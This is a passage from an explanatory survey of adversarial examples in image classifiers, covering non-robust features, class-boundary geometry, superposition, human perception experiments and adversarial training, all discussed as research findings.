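### Are the two kinds of feature really separate?

The result from the dataset with mostly robust features has replicated less well than the relabelling experiment. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the dataset and trained a network on it in the standard way. The network's robust accuracy was 42.2% at an L∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network reached 61.6% at 8/255. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also reports little robustness. In one of its tests at 4/255, a network trained on such a dataset correctly labelled 14.35% of pictures attacked with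 PGD and 12.37% of those attacked with AutoAttack.

If the dataset contained only robust features, a network trained on it should have learned nothing else. Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone and that training has to deal with weaknesses in the network too. This would make sense if the remaining adversarial examples were bugs, but Crawford and colleagues found that most were not, since only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.1.

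They then used this supposedly robust network to make another dataset by the same method. If its features had been robust, the new pictures should have looked somewhat like the objects named by their labels. Instead they looked mostly like the starting pictures, as they do when the method uses a standard network. The supposedly robust network had apparently learned non-robust features from the robust dataset.

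Crawford and colleagues explain this by entanglement. They cite earlier studies which found that robust features can be made up of many useful non-robust ones. For example, a visible wheel might include fine patterns along its edges. A dataset that preserves the wheel then preserves these patterns too, and a network with standard training can use them. On this view, what a network learns depends on both what the pictures contain and how it processes them, so nobody can sort a dataset's features cleanly into robust and non-robust ones.

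This weakens the companion experiment more than the main one. The shifted-label result requires only that perturbations contain some useful information about the target class, even if that information overlaps with what a person can see.

### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

The networks in all of these experiments learned from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features would also be useful to networks that learn without labels, using three such learning methods. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. In diffusion modelling, it learns to remove noise.

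Researchers trained networks with each method on "robust" and "non-robust" versions of CIFAR-10, made as in the companion experiment. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original pictures. For contrastive learning, this ratio was 0.791 with the robust pictures and 0.433 with the non-robust ones. The lowest ratios across all the methods, including ordinary labelled training, were 0.791 for the robust pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

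Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training, not "real" features. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training pictures so that a network will connect it with a label.

The low scores may have a simpler explanation. Each non-robust picture looks like the randomly chosen picture it was made from, and only faint changes connect it with its label. Training without labels does little to make a network learn those changes. The network could do well at filling in patches by learning about the visible dog in a picture labelled "truck", which would not help the linear classifier. The same faint pattern could still be a good sign of a truck in ordinary photographs.

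Their transfer experiments are harder to explain this way. Adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. If every successful image classifier had to rely on the same non-robust features, the examples should have transferred better between training methods. It seems more likely that photographs contain many faint patterns that help predict the class, and that the training method affects which of them a network uses.

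The two groups also use different standards for usefulness. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts the class in new photographs from the same source. Li and colleagues call it truly useful only if several kinds of training can use it, so a feature can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

Researchers still use and dispute the original idea. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends it to medical images and defines a non-robust feature for more than two classes as one that a tiny perturbation can switch from one class to another. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether such features can also mislead networks on unaltered photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) investigates a different possible cause, superposition, in which networks store more features than they have separate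 units for.

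## Why can a faint pattern outweigh the visible object?

An attacked image of a truck still looks like a truck and keeps most of what helped the network recognise it, but a much fainter pattern changes the label. The linear calculation explains part of this, because thousands of tiny changes add up when they all push a score the same way. It doesn't explain why such changes can push a trained network toward nearly every wrong class, or why some wrong classes are easier to reach than others. Some researchers look for the answer in the shape of the boundaries between classes, and others in how a network stores features in its layers.

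### Close boundaries between classes that are easy to separate

A network can make few mistakes on ordinary pictures even when a boundary runs close to nearly all of them. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* gives a simple model of this. Each of two classes is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, with its pictures spread evenly inside. The centres of the balls are 2ε apart, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, which is the best it can do.

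If ε = 0.05, the centres are 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap almost completely. In three dimensions the classifier would be right about 54% of the time, but in 3,072 dimensions it is right at least 98.9% of the time. With so many dimensions, a typical point in a ball is far from the centre overall but very close to it along any one direction. Along the line joining the centres, the points have a standard deviation of only about 0.018, while the boundary is 0.05 from each centre.

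An attacker allowed to move a point by 0.1 can get a wrong label for at least 98.9% of the points, while a random perturbation of the same length gives a wrong label at most 4.2% of the time.

Even the best possible classifier can therefore be highly accurate, stable under noise and weak to attack at the same time. But this happens in the model because the classes themselves nearly coincide, so a small change turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Since a change of 8/255 doesn't turn a truck into a frog, the model doesn't explain why a network puts a boundary so close to a truck. It only shows how a classifier can do well on accuracy and noise tests despite having a boundary that close.

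### Class regions that nearly fill the space

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) suggests that this happens because natural pictures occupy only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pictures. Many directions lead away from that part into regions with no training examples. Training can therefore place the boundary between classes well among natural pictures but badly just beside them.

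Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space each class takes up. For a given class, they considered every possible picture to which the network assigns that class with more than 90% confidence. To collect samples from this region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passed 90%. They then calculated the variance λ of the samples in each independent direction and combined the results:

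dimension = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is 3,072. If the samples varied equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the formula would give 9/3 = 3.

For a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the region that the network assigned to each class had about 3,060 dimensions, while natural pictures of a class had about 10. A different method of estimating dimension gave at least 500 for the network's regions and about 20 for natural pictures.

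Salvatore and his co-authors argue that a region with so many dimensions must come close to any picture whatever. A wire hanging in a room is far from most points in the room, but a block that nearly fills the room is not. To make this precise, they replaced the class region with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random, and derived its approximate expected squared distance from a random picture:

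(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid doesn't span, it and the picture differ like two random numbers from 0 to 1, so the squared gap averages 1/6. In the directions that it does span, the picture is about √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and the ellipsoid extends R towards the picture from there.

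With 10 dimensions, the squared distance is about 510, so the ellipsoid is 22.6 away, which is about the distance between two random pictures. With all 3,072 dimensions and the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, the squared distance falls to about 50, so the ellipsoid is only about 7 away.

That is a large drop, but 7 is still fourteen times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5 and about four times the length of a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255. The formula shows the direction of the effect but falls well short of explaining how small real attacks are.

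The measurement of 3,060 dimensions also has a weakness. The search starts from noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the confidence passes 90%. If a tiny change turns any noise into a "frog", the samples will stay as spread out as the noise they came from. The high dimension could then result from the class region being close to everything, rather than cause it.

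Further evidence comes from a correlation across 18 networks. Those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, and their regions lay further from other pictures. The study did not reduce the dimension directly to test whether robustness would increase.

This account predicts that, for a standard network, all wrong classes should be close. The ten CIFAR-10 classes had regions of roughly the same dimension. Salvatore and colleagues found the same with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, where the region for "a photo of a cat" had 2,650 dimensions and the one for "a photo of a truck" had 2,652. With larger pictures, even a string of random letters had a region about as large as those of real descriptions. So the account explains why an attacker can reach "frog" from a truck, but not why "automobile" should be easier to reach.

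### How many directions lead to a boundary?

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that the boundary comes close to a picture in many directions, whereas results from the two-class CIFAR-10 networks had suggested only one or a few. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and with a standard network even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. The boundary also usually stayed close between these directions, at least where the researchers could measure it without leaving the allowed brightness range.

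Fifty directions give an attacker many options, but random noise mostly falls outside them. It spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, so only about 13% of its length (the square root of 50/3,072) lies in the space that those 50 directions span. This is consistent with the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), which notes that the boundary looks far away in most random slices through the space around a picture.

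Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and flattened them. It also usually increased the variety of wrong classes found along the 50 directions. This seems to conflict with Bai and colleagues' finding that adversarial training separates animals from vehicles more clearly, but they counted the classes reached by attacks within a fixed size limit, whereas Paiton and colleagues counted the class in each direction however far away it was. With the adversarially trained network, the perturbations became noticeable at around the twentieth direction. An unlikely class can therefore appear along the fortieth direction even if untargeted attacks hardly ever produce it.

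### Three features in two dimensions

In superposition, a network stores more features than a layer has units. It does this by giving each feature a direction in the layer's space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little trouble if only a few features are present at once.

Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features. A and B are two kinds of faint texture, and the third is frog skin. Their directions are:

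- A: (1, 0)
- B: (0, 1)
- frog skin: (0.71, 0.71)

The layer's output is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read the strength of a feature, the next layer multiplies the output by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If A is present with strength 1, the output is (1, 0) and the reading for frog skin is 0.71, though there is no frog skin in the picture. If A and B are both present with strength 1, the output is (1, 1) and the reading rises to 1.41, which is higher than the reading of 1 that real frog skin gives at strength 1.

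The network can suppress some of these false readings by subtracting 0.8 and replacing negative results with zero. A alone then gives 0, and real frog skin gives 0.2, but A and B together still give 0.61. If the two textures rarely occur together in photographs, this mistake adds almost nothing to the training loss, but an attacker can add both textures to an image.

In general, writing aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction (with length 1), the reading for feature j is

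aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all the other features

The sum is called interference. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with frog skin by 0.05, an attacker who raises each feature by 0.2 raises the frog skin reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. This is the same linear calculation as before, with features in place of pixel values.

Overlap doesn't always help the attacker. If the direction for frog skin were (0.71, −0.71), A and B would cancel and the reading would be 0. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) uses the same two arrangements for three classes. In one, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the inputs for class 3 unchanged, while in the other it changes them strongly. Both networks store three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine what an attack looks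 like.

### Experiments on toy networks

In a real network, researchers don't know the full list of features, so they can't measure superposition exactly. They can measure it in a toy network whose inputs are the features themselves. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. These networks have no classes, so an attack is more successful the more error it causes in the recovered values.

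Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, from always to one time in ten. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them in the same 20 units, which generally made the networks more vulnerable. The exception was that vulnerability dipped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes the inputs used in the test, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks look more robust.

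They then intervened in the other direction, using adversarial training to make the toy networks less vulnerable. The networks trained this way also stored fewer features per unit. In the networks compared, the average overlap between features was about twice as high without adversarial training.

Stevinson and colleagues built a toy task in which each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network passes this input through a narrow layer. When that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's label without also changing the correct one. When it had two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92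 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions average 0.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops its non-robust features and so has fewer to store. He used the same kind of toy network, multiplying 30 features by 6 to make them strong and 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tried. At two of those levels, a network with standard training had dropped none.

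The experiment's design makes this striking match hard to avoid. The attack could change the input by 10% of its average length, which comes to about 1.3 when each feature is present a fifth of the time. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can easily overwhelm it. Weak features also contribute very little to the error that the network is trained to reduce, so dropping them adds little to that error. By contrast, a network that ignored the non-robust features in photographs might lose a lot of clean accuracy. Elimadi didn't test the idea on image classifiers and describes his two kinds of feature as an approximation.

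These experiments make a good case that superposition can cause vulnerability. They are interventions, and in two of them the vulnerability shrinks or disappears when the superposition does. But all of them use networks built to have this problem.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, some of them with adversarial training at different strengths. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which suggests that those networks had less superposition. Although the experiment varied adversarial training directly, autoencoder error is an indirect measure of superposition. It might also fall if the robust networks' outputs were simpler in some other way,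 but Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of an alternative explanation.

In the last stage of the network, an average clean picture activated 126 of the autoencoder's features and a picture attacked with PGD activated 351, which also fits the theory. However, the fast gradient sign method hardly increased the number (128), so apparently not every attack activates many extra features in that stage.

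*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which used a different measure, found that adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was demanding for the size of the network. When the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, it could use more features instead. The ResNet-18 result on ImageNet may therefore not carry over to CIFAR-10.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network. Stevinson and colleagues partly solved this problem by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten logits. A narrower layer forces the directions of the ten classes to overlap more.

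In one of their examples, an attack made the network label a truck as an automobile. It also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised that for "ship", as the overlaps between class directions predicted. The third column below shows how well the overlaps predicted these side effects on average, excluding the true and predicted classes. The attacks used a budget of 2/255.

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
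|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use the last column to argue that the vulnerability isn't just due to reduced capacity, since a loss of capacity should have lowered the values in that column along with clean accuracy. The column also counts against superposition in this layer as the main cause, because accuracy under attack rose by barely two points when the overlap between classes fell by a factor of five. In the last layer, superposition seems to influence what an attack does to the other classes much more than whether the attack works.

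Features may still overlap in all the earlier layers, which this experiment didn't control. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that a vulnerable network must have it.

### Do these explanations compete?

These explanations mostly describe the same thing at different levels. Overlapping features are one of several ways a network can end up with a boundary close to a picture. The classifier in the two-ball model uses a single score, so it has no overlapping features, but an attacker can still fool it with a tiny change.

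Researchers disagree about whether some patterns in photographs are non-robust in themselves. Stevinson and colleagues think that whether a pattern is fragile depends on how the network stores it, so the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Gorton and Lewis say the relabelling experiments also fit their account, because an attack combines features that are useful on their own.

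Transfer between networks doesn't settle whether superposition explains adversarial examples. In the toy task with classes, attacks transferred to another network 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced both networks to arrange their features the same way, and only 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement free. Superposition can therefore account for both ordinary adversarial examples, which often transfer, and Nakkiran's, which hardly ever do, but this flexibility makes the theory harder to refute.

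A better test would reduce the overlap in every layer of an image classifier without changing its training data or its clean accuracy. If superposition is the main cause, robust accuracy should rise a lot. If the patterns themselves are, it should hardly change, because the network would still be using them. The account based on dimension needs a similar test, in which researchers shrink the class regions by some method other than adversarial training.

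### Why some pairs of classes are easier

The two-class networks give a rough measure of which boundaries are close. The average Euclidean length of a successful attack on a test picture was 0.35 for cat and dog and 0.97 for frog and truck. The average across pairs was 0.61 for two animals, 1.04 for two vehicles and 1.16 for an animal and a vehicle. Animals are therefore close to one another, but vehicles are hardly closer to other vehicles than to animals. The figure for cat and truck (0.72) is slightly below the one for automobile and truck (0.74).

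These lengths come from a crude attack on separately trained networks, so small differences mean little. At the extremes, though, lower accuracy on clean images went with shorter perturbations. The cat and dog network had the lowest clean accuracy of the 45, at 82.6%, and the shortest average perturbation, while the automobile and horse network had the highest accuracy, at 98.8%, and the longest average perturbation.

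Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, offer a geometric reason to expect this. For a synthetic dataset of points on high-dimensional spheres, they proved that the share of points any classifier gets wrong limits how far the average point can be from the nearest error. If something similar applies to photographs, classes that a network often confuses without an attack should also have the closest boundaries.

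Superposition leads to a similar conclusion. When Stevinson and colleagues trained their networks from different random starting weights, the ten classes ended up in similar arrangements, with "cat" nearer to "dog", for example. They suggest that the arrangement reflects which classes the network ordinarily confuses. They also started from a vision transformer pretrained on over 14 million other images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to 100%, and its classes ended up about equally far apart, in an order that differed between training runs. If this spacing determines which errors are easy, untargeted attacks on such a network should make it label trucks "frog" about as often as "automobile".

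## Do people see anything of the wrong class?

Labeling an altered picture of a truck "frog" is evidence that a network is brittle only if the picture still shows a truck. If people also see a frog, the mistake isn't absurd. Several research groups have shown attacked pictures to people, but they set very different tasks. People may correctly guess that a network answered "frog" without seeing a frog, and a perturbation may slightly bias their choices toward "frog" while the truck stays clear.

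### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told people that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers about pictures, and asked them to guess its answers. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant responded. One of the eight experiments used 100 handwritten digits that a network misread after an attack changed up to 14% of their pixels. Participants chose from the nine digits other than the correct one, so random guessing would match the network 11% of the time. After Zhou and Firestone excluded careless participants, 164 remained, and 89% of them matched the network more often than chance.

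Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that the 89% is the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, not the share of answers that matched. Someone who beats chance by a single picture counts as much as someone who matches the network every time, so the figure doesn't show that nearly everyone could read the wrong digit in the picture. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that in an experiment with 48 pictures and 48 labels, the same method would have reported 45% agreement for blindfolded participants. They used the original data to work out the average agreement, shown here next to the original measure.

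| Pictures | People | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns showing no object | 185 | 2 labels | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| The same patterns | 161 | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 167 | 8 pictures | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 164 | 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch near one corner | 195 | 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
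| Computer models of objects with an altered surface | 368 | 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both figures for the digits are correct, because most people did slightly better than guessing. Participants couldn't choose the original digit, so the experiment doesn't show whether they still saw it. According to Zhou and Firestone, the researchers who made these digits had found that people didn't change their original reading. Agreement was much higher for the photographs with a noisy patch, but the patch sometimes looks like a small version of the wrong object.

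Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, all with pictures that contain no real object. In one, 200 people labelled ten patterns, choosing between the network's label and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked alternatives that shared a visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". People could rule out most random labels by the colour alone, but the alternatives the researchers picked, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, fit the curve about as well as a volcano does.

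The choice of pictures also mattered. People did no better than chance with coloured static that Dujmović and colleagues generated themselves. Another experiment used 20 patterns that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the options were hard to tell apart.

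The critique seems right about the size of the effect. Zhou and Firestone don't claim that their participants recognised the wrong object. They distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. Neither a classifier nor the participants could express this difference, because both had to pick a label.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the network's answer when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel, as most attacks on CIFAR-10 do. They suggested that human eyesight may be too limited to pick up such changes. If so, people's resistance to these attacks would show only that they can't see the changes, not that they have a better way of recognising objects.

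That explanation works better for very small perturbations than for the usual budget of 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person judged 50 pictures, which showed ten birds unaltered and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. With two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. People mostly missed the smallest perturbations but spotted more than 80% of those at 8/255. The photographs were 224×224 pixels and the participants had seen examples beforehand, so the rate may not hold for CIFAR-10. Still, people can apparently see that something is wrong with a picture at this budget, which is very different from seeing the wrong class in it, such as a frog in a picture of a truck.

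*SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for collecting similar judgements about attacks with no fixed limit on pixel changes. Each participant sees a mix of 106 real and attacked pictures and rates how modified each one looks. These ratings help show whether an attack is subtle, but not which object people see.

### A slight bias toward the wrong class

Researchers can test whether a perturbation affects what people see by making the task hard enough for a small effect to show. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, did this by showing each picture for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white noise. In each session, the participants, 38 in total, pressed one of two buttons (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage), so chance accuracy was 50%.

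The researchers designed the pictures to affect people as much as possible. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the picture roughly as the human eye does. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This keeps the amount of noise the same, but the pattern no longer lines up with the object. The flipped perturbation changed the labels given by two other networks in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

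People made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the real one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reported the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, where they gave the average rise in errors as 4 to 9 percentage points.

To test whether people made more errors only because the perturbation hid important parts of the object, Elsayed and colleagues included pictures for which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb a picture of an airplane toward "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. If the perturbation only spoiled the picture, people would choose "dog" half the time. They chose the targeted class significantly more often than that in all three groups of animals and vegetables, which shows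 that the perturbation biased them toward that class. When the researchers split the responses by speed, the bias was significant only for fast ones.

Elsayed and colleagues suspect that the short viewing time matters because it leaves the brain little time to send signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, a kind of feedback that the networks they attacked lack. With unlimited time, people generally saw the original object, so the researchers concluded that they had fooled hurried viewers without changing the picture's true class.

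Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps. In their most telling experiment, 389 people recruited online saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for example of an omelette, with one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". They had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. The two versions differ only in their perturbations, so the omelette itself can't favour either answer.

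At 2 steps, people chose the version that matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that was not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the perturbation and averaged about 6 percentage points above chance across all the sizes tested. Two other experiments, each with nearly 400 people, found biases of similar size. One compared a perturbation with its mirror image, and the other a picture perturbed toward its true class with one perturbed away from it.

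A bias of 2 points is far too small to notice in any single answer. When people classified one picture at a time, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Perturbations can therefore contain something that people also faintly associate with the wrong class, as expected from the argument about non-robust features, without hiding the real object.

Comparisons like 52% against 85.3% are a little unfair to networks, though, because an attacker can compute and follow a network's gradient but can't do this with a person's brain. In each of these experiments, the researchers made the pictures to fool networks and then tried them on people. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with plenty of time might still be vulnerable to attacks designed to fool people. The studies do show that people resist perturbations made for networks, which is enough for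 the truck example.

### Seeing the wrong object

Perturbations affect people much more when the attacked network has been trained to resist them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small perturbations made with standard networks hardly changed which category people reported, but that those made with robust networks strongly disrupted people's reports, almost as much as they disrupted the robust networks. They could also push people toward a category chosen in advance.

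Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found the same problem on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used adversarial training to build a network that correctly labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack at 8/255. The attack succeeded on the other 2,629. Three members of the research team labelled all of these in batches of 100, at home or in the office, over several days and with no time limit. They chose from the ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and marked their confidence as low or high. They labelled each attacked picture before seeing the unaltered version. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process pictures as well as text, also labelled the attacked pictures.

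The paper reports an average human accuracy of 90.46% on all 10,000 pictures, but the three people saw only the 2,629 that the network had got wrong. The figure assumes that they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. This implies that they gave the original label to an average of about 1,675 of the pictures they saw, or 64%. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44%.

Some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise even when unaltered, so not every human error was due to the attack. But the three people did 25% worse on average on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions, and each did at least 21% worse.

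Bartoldson and colleagues then counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, about 28% of those that fooled the network and 7% of the whole test set. Their claim that roughly 10% of attacked pictures are invalid comes from the human error rate, which is 9.54% on the same assumption about the other 7,371 pictures. By either figure, a noticeable share of the "errors" made by a network this robust are on pictures whose original label no longer fits.

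The invalid pictures fall into two groups. Some are ambiguous and show no clear object. Others, which the researchers call deceptive, show an object of the wrong class, and at least two of the three people gave them the same wrong label as the network. About 280 of the invalid pictures (39%) were deceptive. Because most viewers made the same errors on these pictures, the errors are not evidence that the network classifies images differently from people.

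It's debatable whether the attack fooled people here or changed the picture's true class. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. If people with unlimited time decide what a picture shows, by definition nobody can fool them. Researchers who think an attack has fooled such people need some other way to establish the true class. The distinction makes little difference for judging the network, because if an attacked picture of a horse looks like a dog to most people, "dog" isn't an absurd answer, whatever the dataset's label.

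Removing the 727 invalid pictures from the test raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from about 90% to 96.46%. The human figures aren't robust accuracies in the usual sense, because the attack targeted the network, not the people who labelled the pictures. The original human estimate is close to the ceiling that the paper's scaling laws predict for networks.

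The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three participants, all from the team that had an interest in the result. The task had no "I can't tell" option, so some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. The rule for valid pictures reduces this problem by requiring either high confidence or a second correct answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) addresses it more directly by including a "Cannot tell" button in a test interface for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. The interface shows each picture enlarged but unsmoothed above this button and ten class buttons, and includes unaltered pictures to check that participants are paying attention. A larger version of Bartoldson's study could use the same design to separate pictures that show the wrong object from pictures that show nothing recognisable.

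It would also help to record how answers vary between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) did this for synthetic handwritten digits placed near networks' boundaries between classes. The researchers excluded 154 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, and the remaining 246 labelled 19,952 digits in total. Participants chose from all ten digits, so chance was 10%, and the researchers used their answers to estimate how likely people were to make each choice. If people split evenly between "3" and "8" on a picture, no single label is clearly right, and a majority vote would hide this.

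### Why robust networks give different pictures

The difference between the two kinds of network comes from the features each one uses. Suppose a standard network labels a picture "truck" when the values of a robust feature (the visible outline) and a non-robust one (a faint pattern) add up to more than zero. An attack lowers the outline from 0.6 to 0.4 and the pattern from 0.5 to −0.6. The total falls to −0.2, so the label changes, but a person who relies on the outline still sees a truck.

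Suppose adversarial training has taught a second network to use only the outline. The attack fails on this truck, because 0.4 is still positive. It can succeed only on pictures whose outline starts below 0.2. If the outline starts at 0.1, the attack lowers it to −0.1, and a person who relies on the outline may see the wrong object too.

This simplified example shows two reasons why the pictures differ. To fool a robust network, an attacker has to change features that people also use. The attack also succeeds on fewer pictures, usually ones that were already close to another class. An attack on a standard network can succeed on almost every picture, including the clearest ones.

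Results on real pictures fit this explanation. When Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures to suit an adversarially trained network, the visible object changed more than when they did the same for a standard network. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on their robust network altered edges, textures and colours in the important parts of the picture. Even the weaker attack used during training changed one picture of a horse into something that people could take for either a horse or a dog.

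*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concluded that a network can resist small perturbations and still group pictures differently from people. The study compared networks with people on 1,008 pictures. Ten of the 64 participants judged each picture, choosing between two categories, so chance was 50%.

Invalid pictures are also unlikely to explain the truck labelled "frog". Bartoldson and colleagues print fifteen attacked pictures, some valid and some invalid, with the network's wrong labels. In fourteen, the network mistakes one animal for another or one vehicle for another, such as a cat for a bird or an airplane for a ship. The exception is a bird labelled "airplane". The researchers chose these examples, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that untargeted attacks on adversarially trained networks almost never turn a truck into a frog.

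Carlini and Wagner altered their truck picture to fool a network without adversarial training, and their attacks usually needed only a few brightness steps. People resisted perturbations of this kind in Gaziv's and Veerabadran's experiments, so they would probably still call the picture a truck. But those experiments used larger photographs, and Bartoldson's participants saw only pictures made against a robust network. The assumption is therefore well supported but still partly an inference for tiny CIFAR-10 pictures attacked through a standard network.

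## Does training against attacks remove the brittleness?

Standard training uses no attacked pictures, so it doesn't penalise weights that leave a network easy to fool. Adversarial training does, because it attacks the pictures the network trains on. On CIFAR-10 it has produced networks that correctly label almost three quarters of the test pictures under attack at 8/255, while networks with standard training get almost none right. But adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than networks with standard training, and an attack can still make the best of them mislabel about one in five of the pictures it otherwise gets right.

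### One training step

Standard training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss even when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each picture:

minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the list of weights, f_θ is the network with those weights, and S is the set of perturbations within the budget.

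Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training estimates it with PGD. In the recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues used, one training step goes roughly like this:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled pictures and move each one to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
2. Keep the weights fixed and alter each picture with ten steps of PGD, each of size 2/255.
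3. Run the altered pictures through the network and compute the loss, using the original labels.
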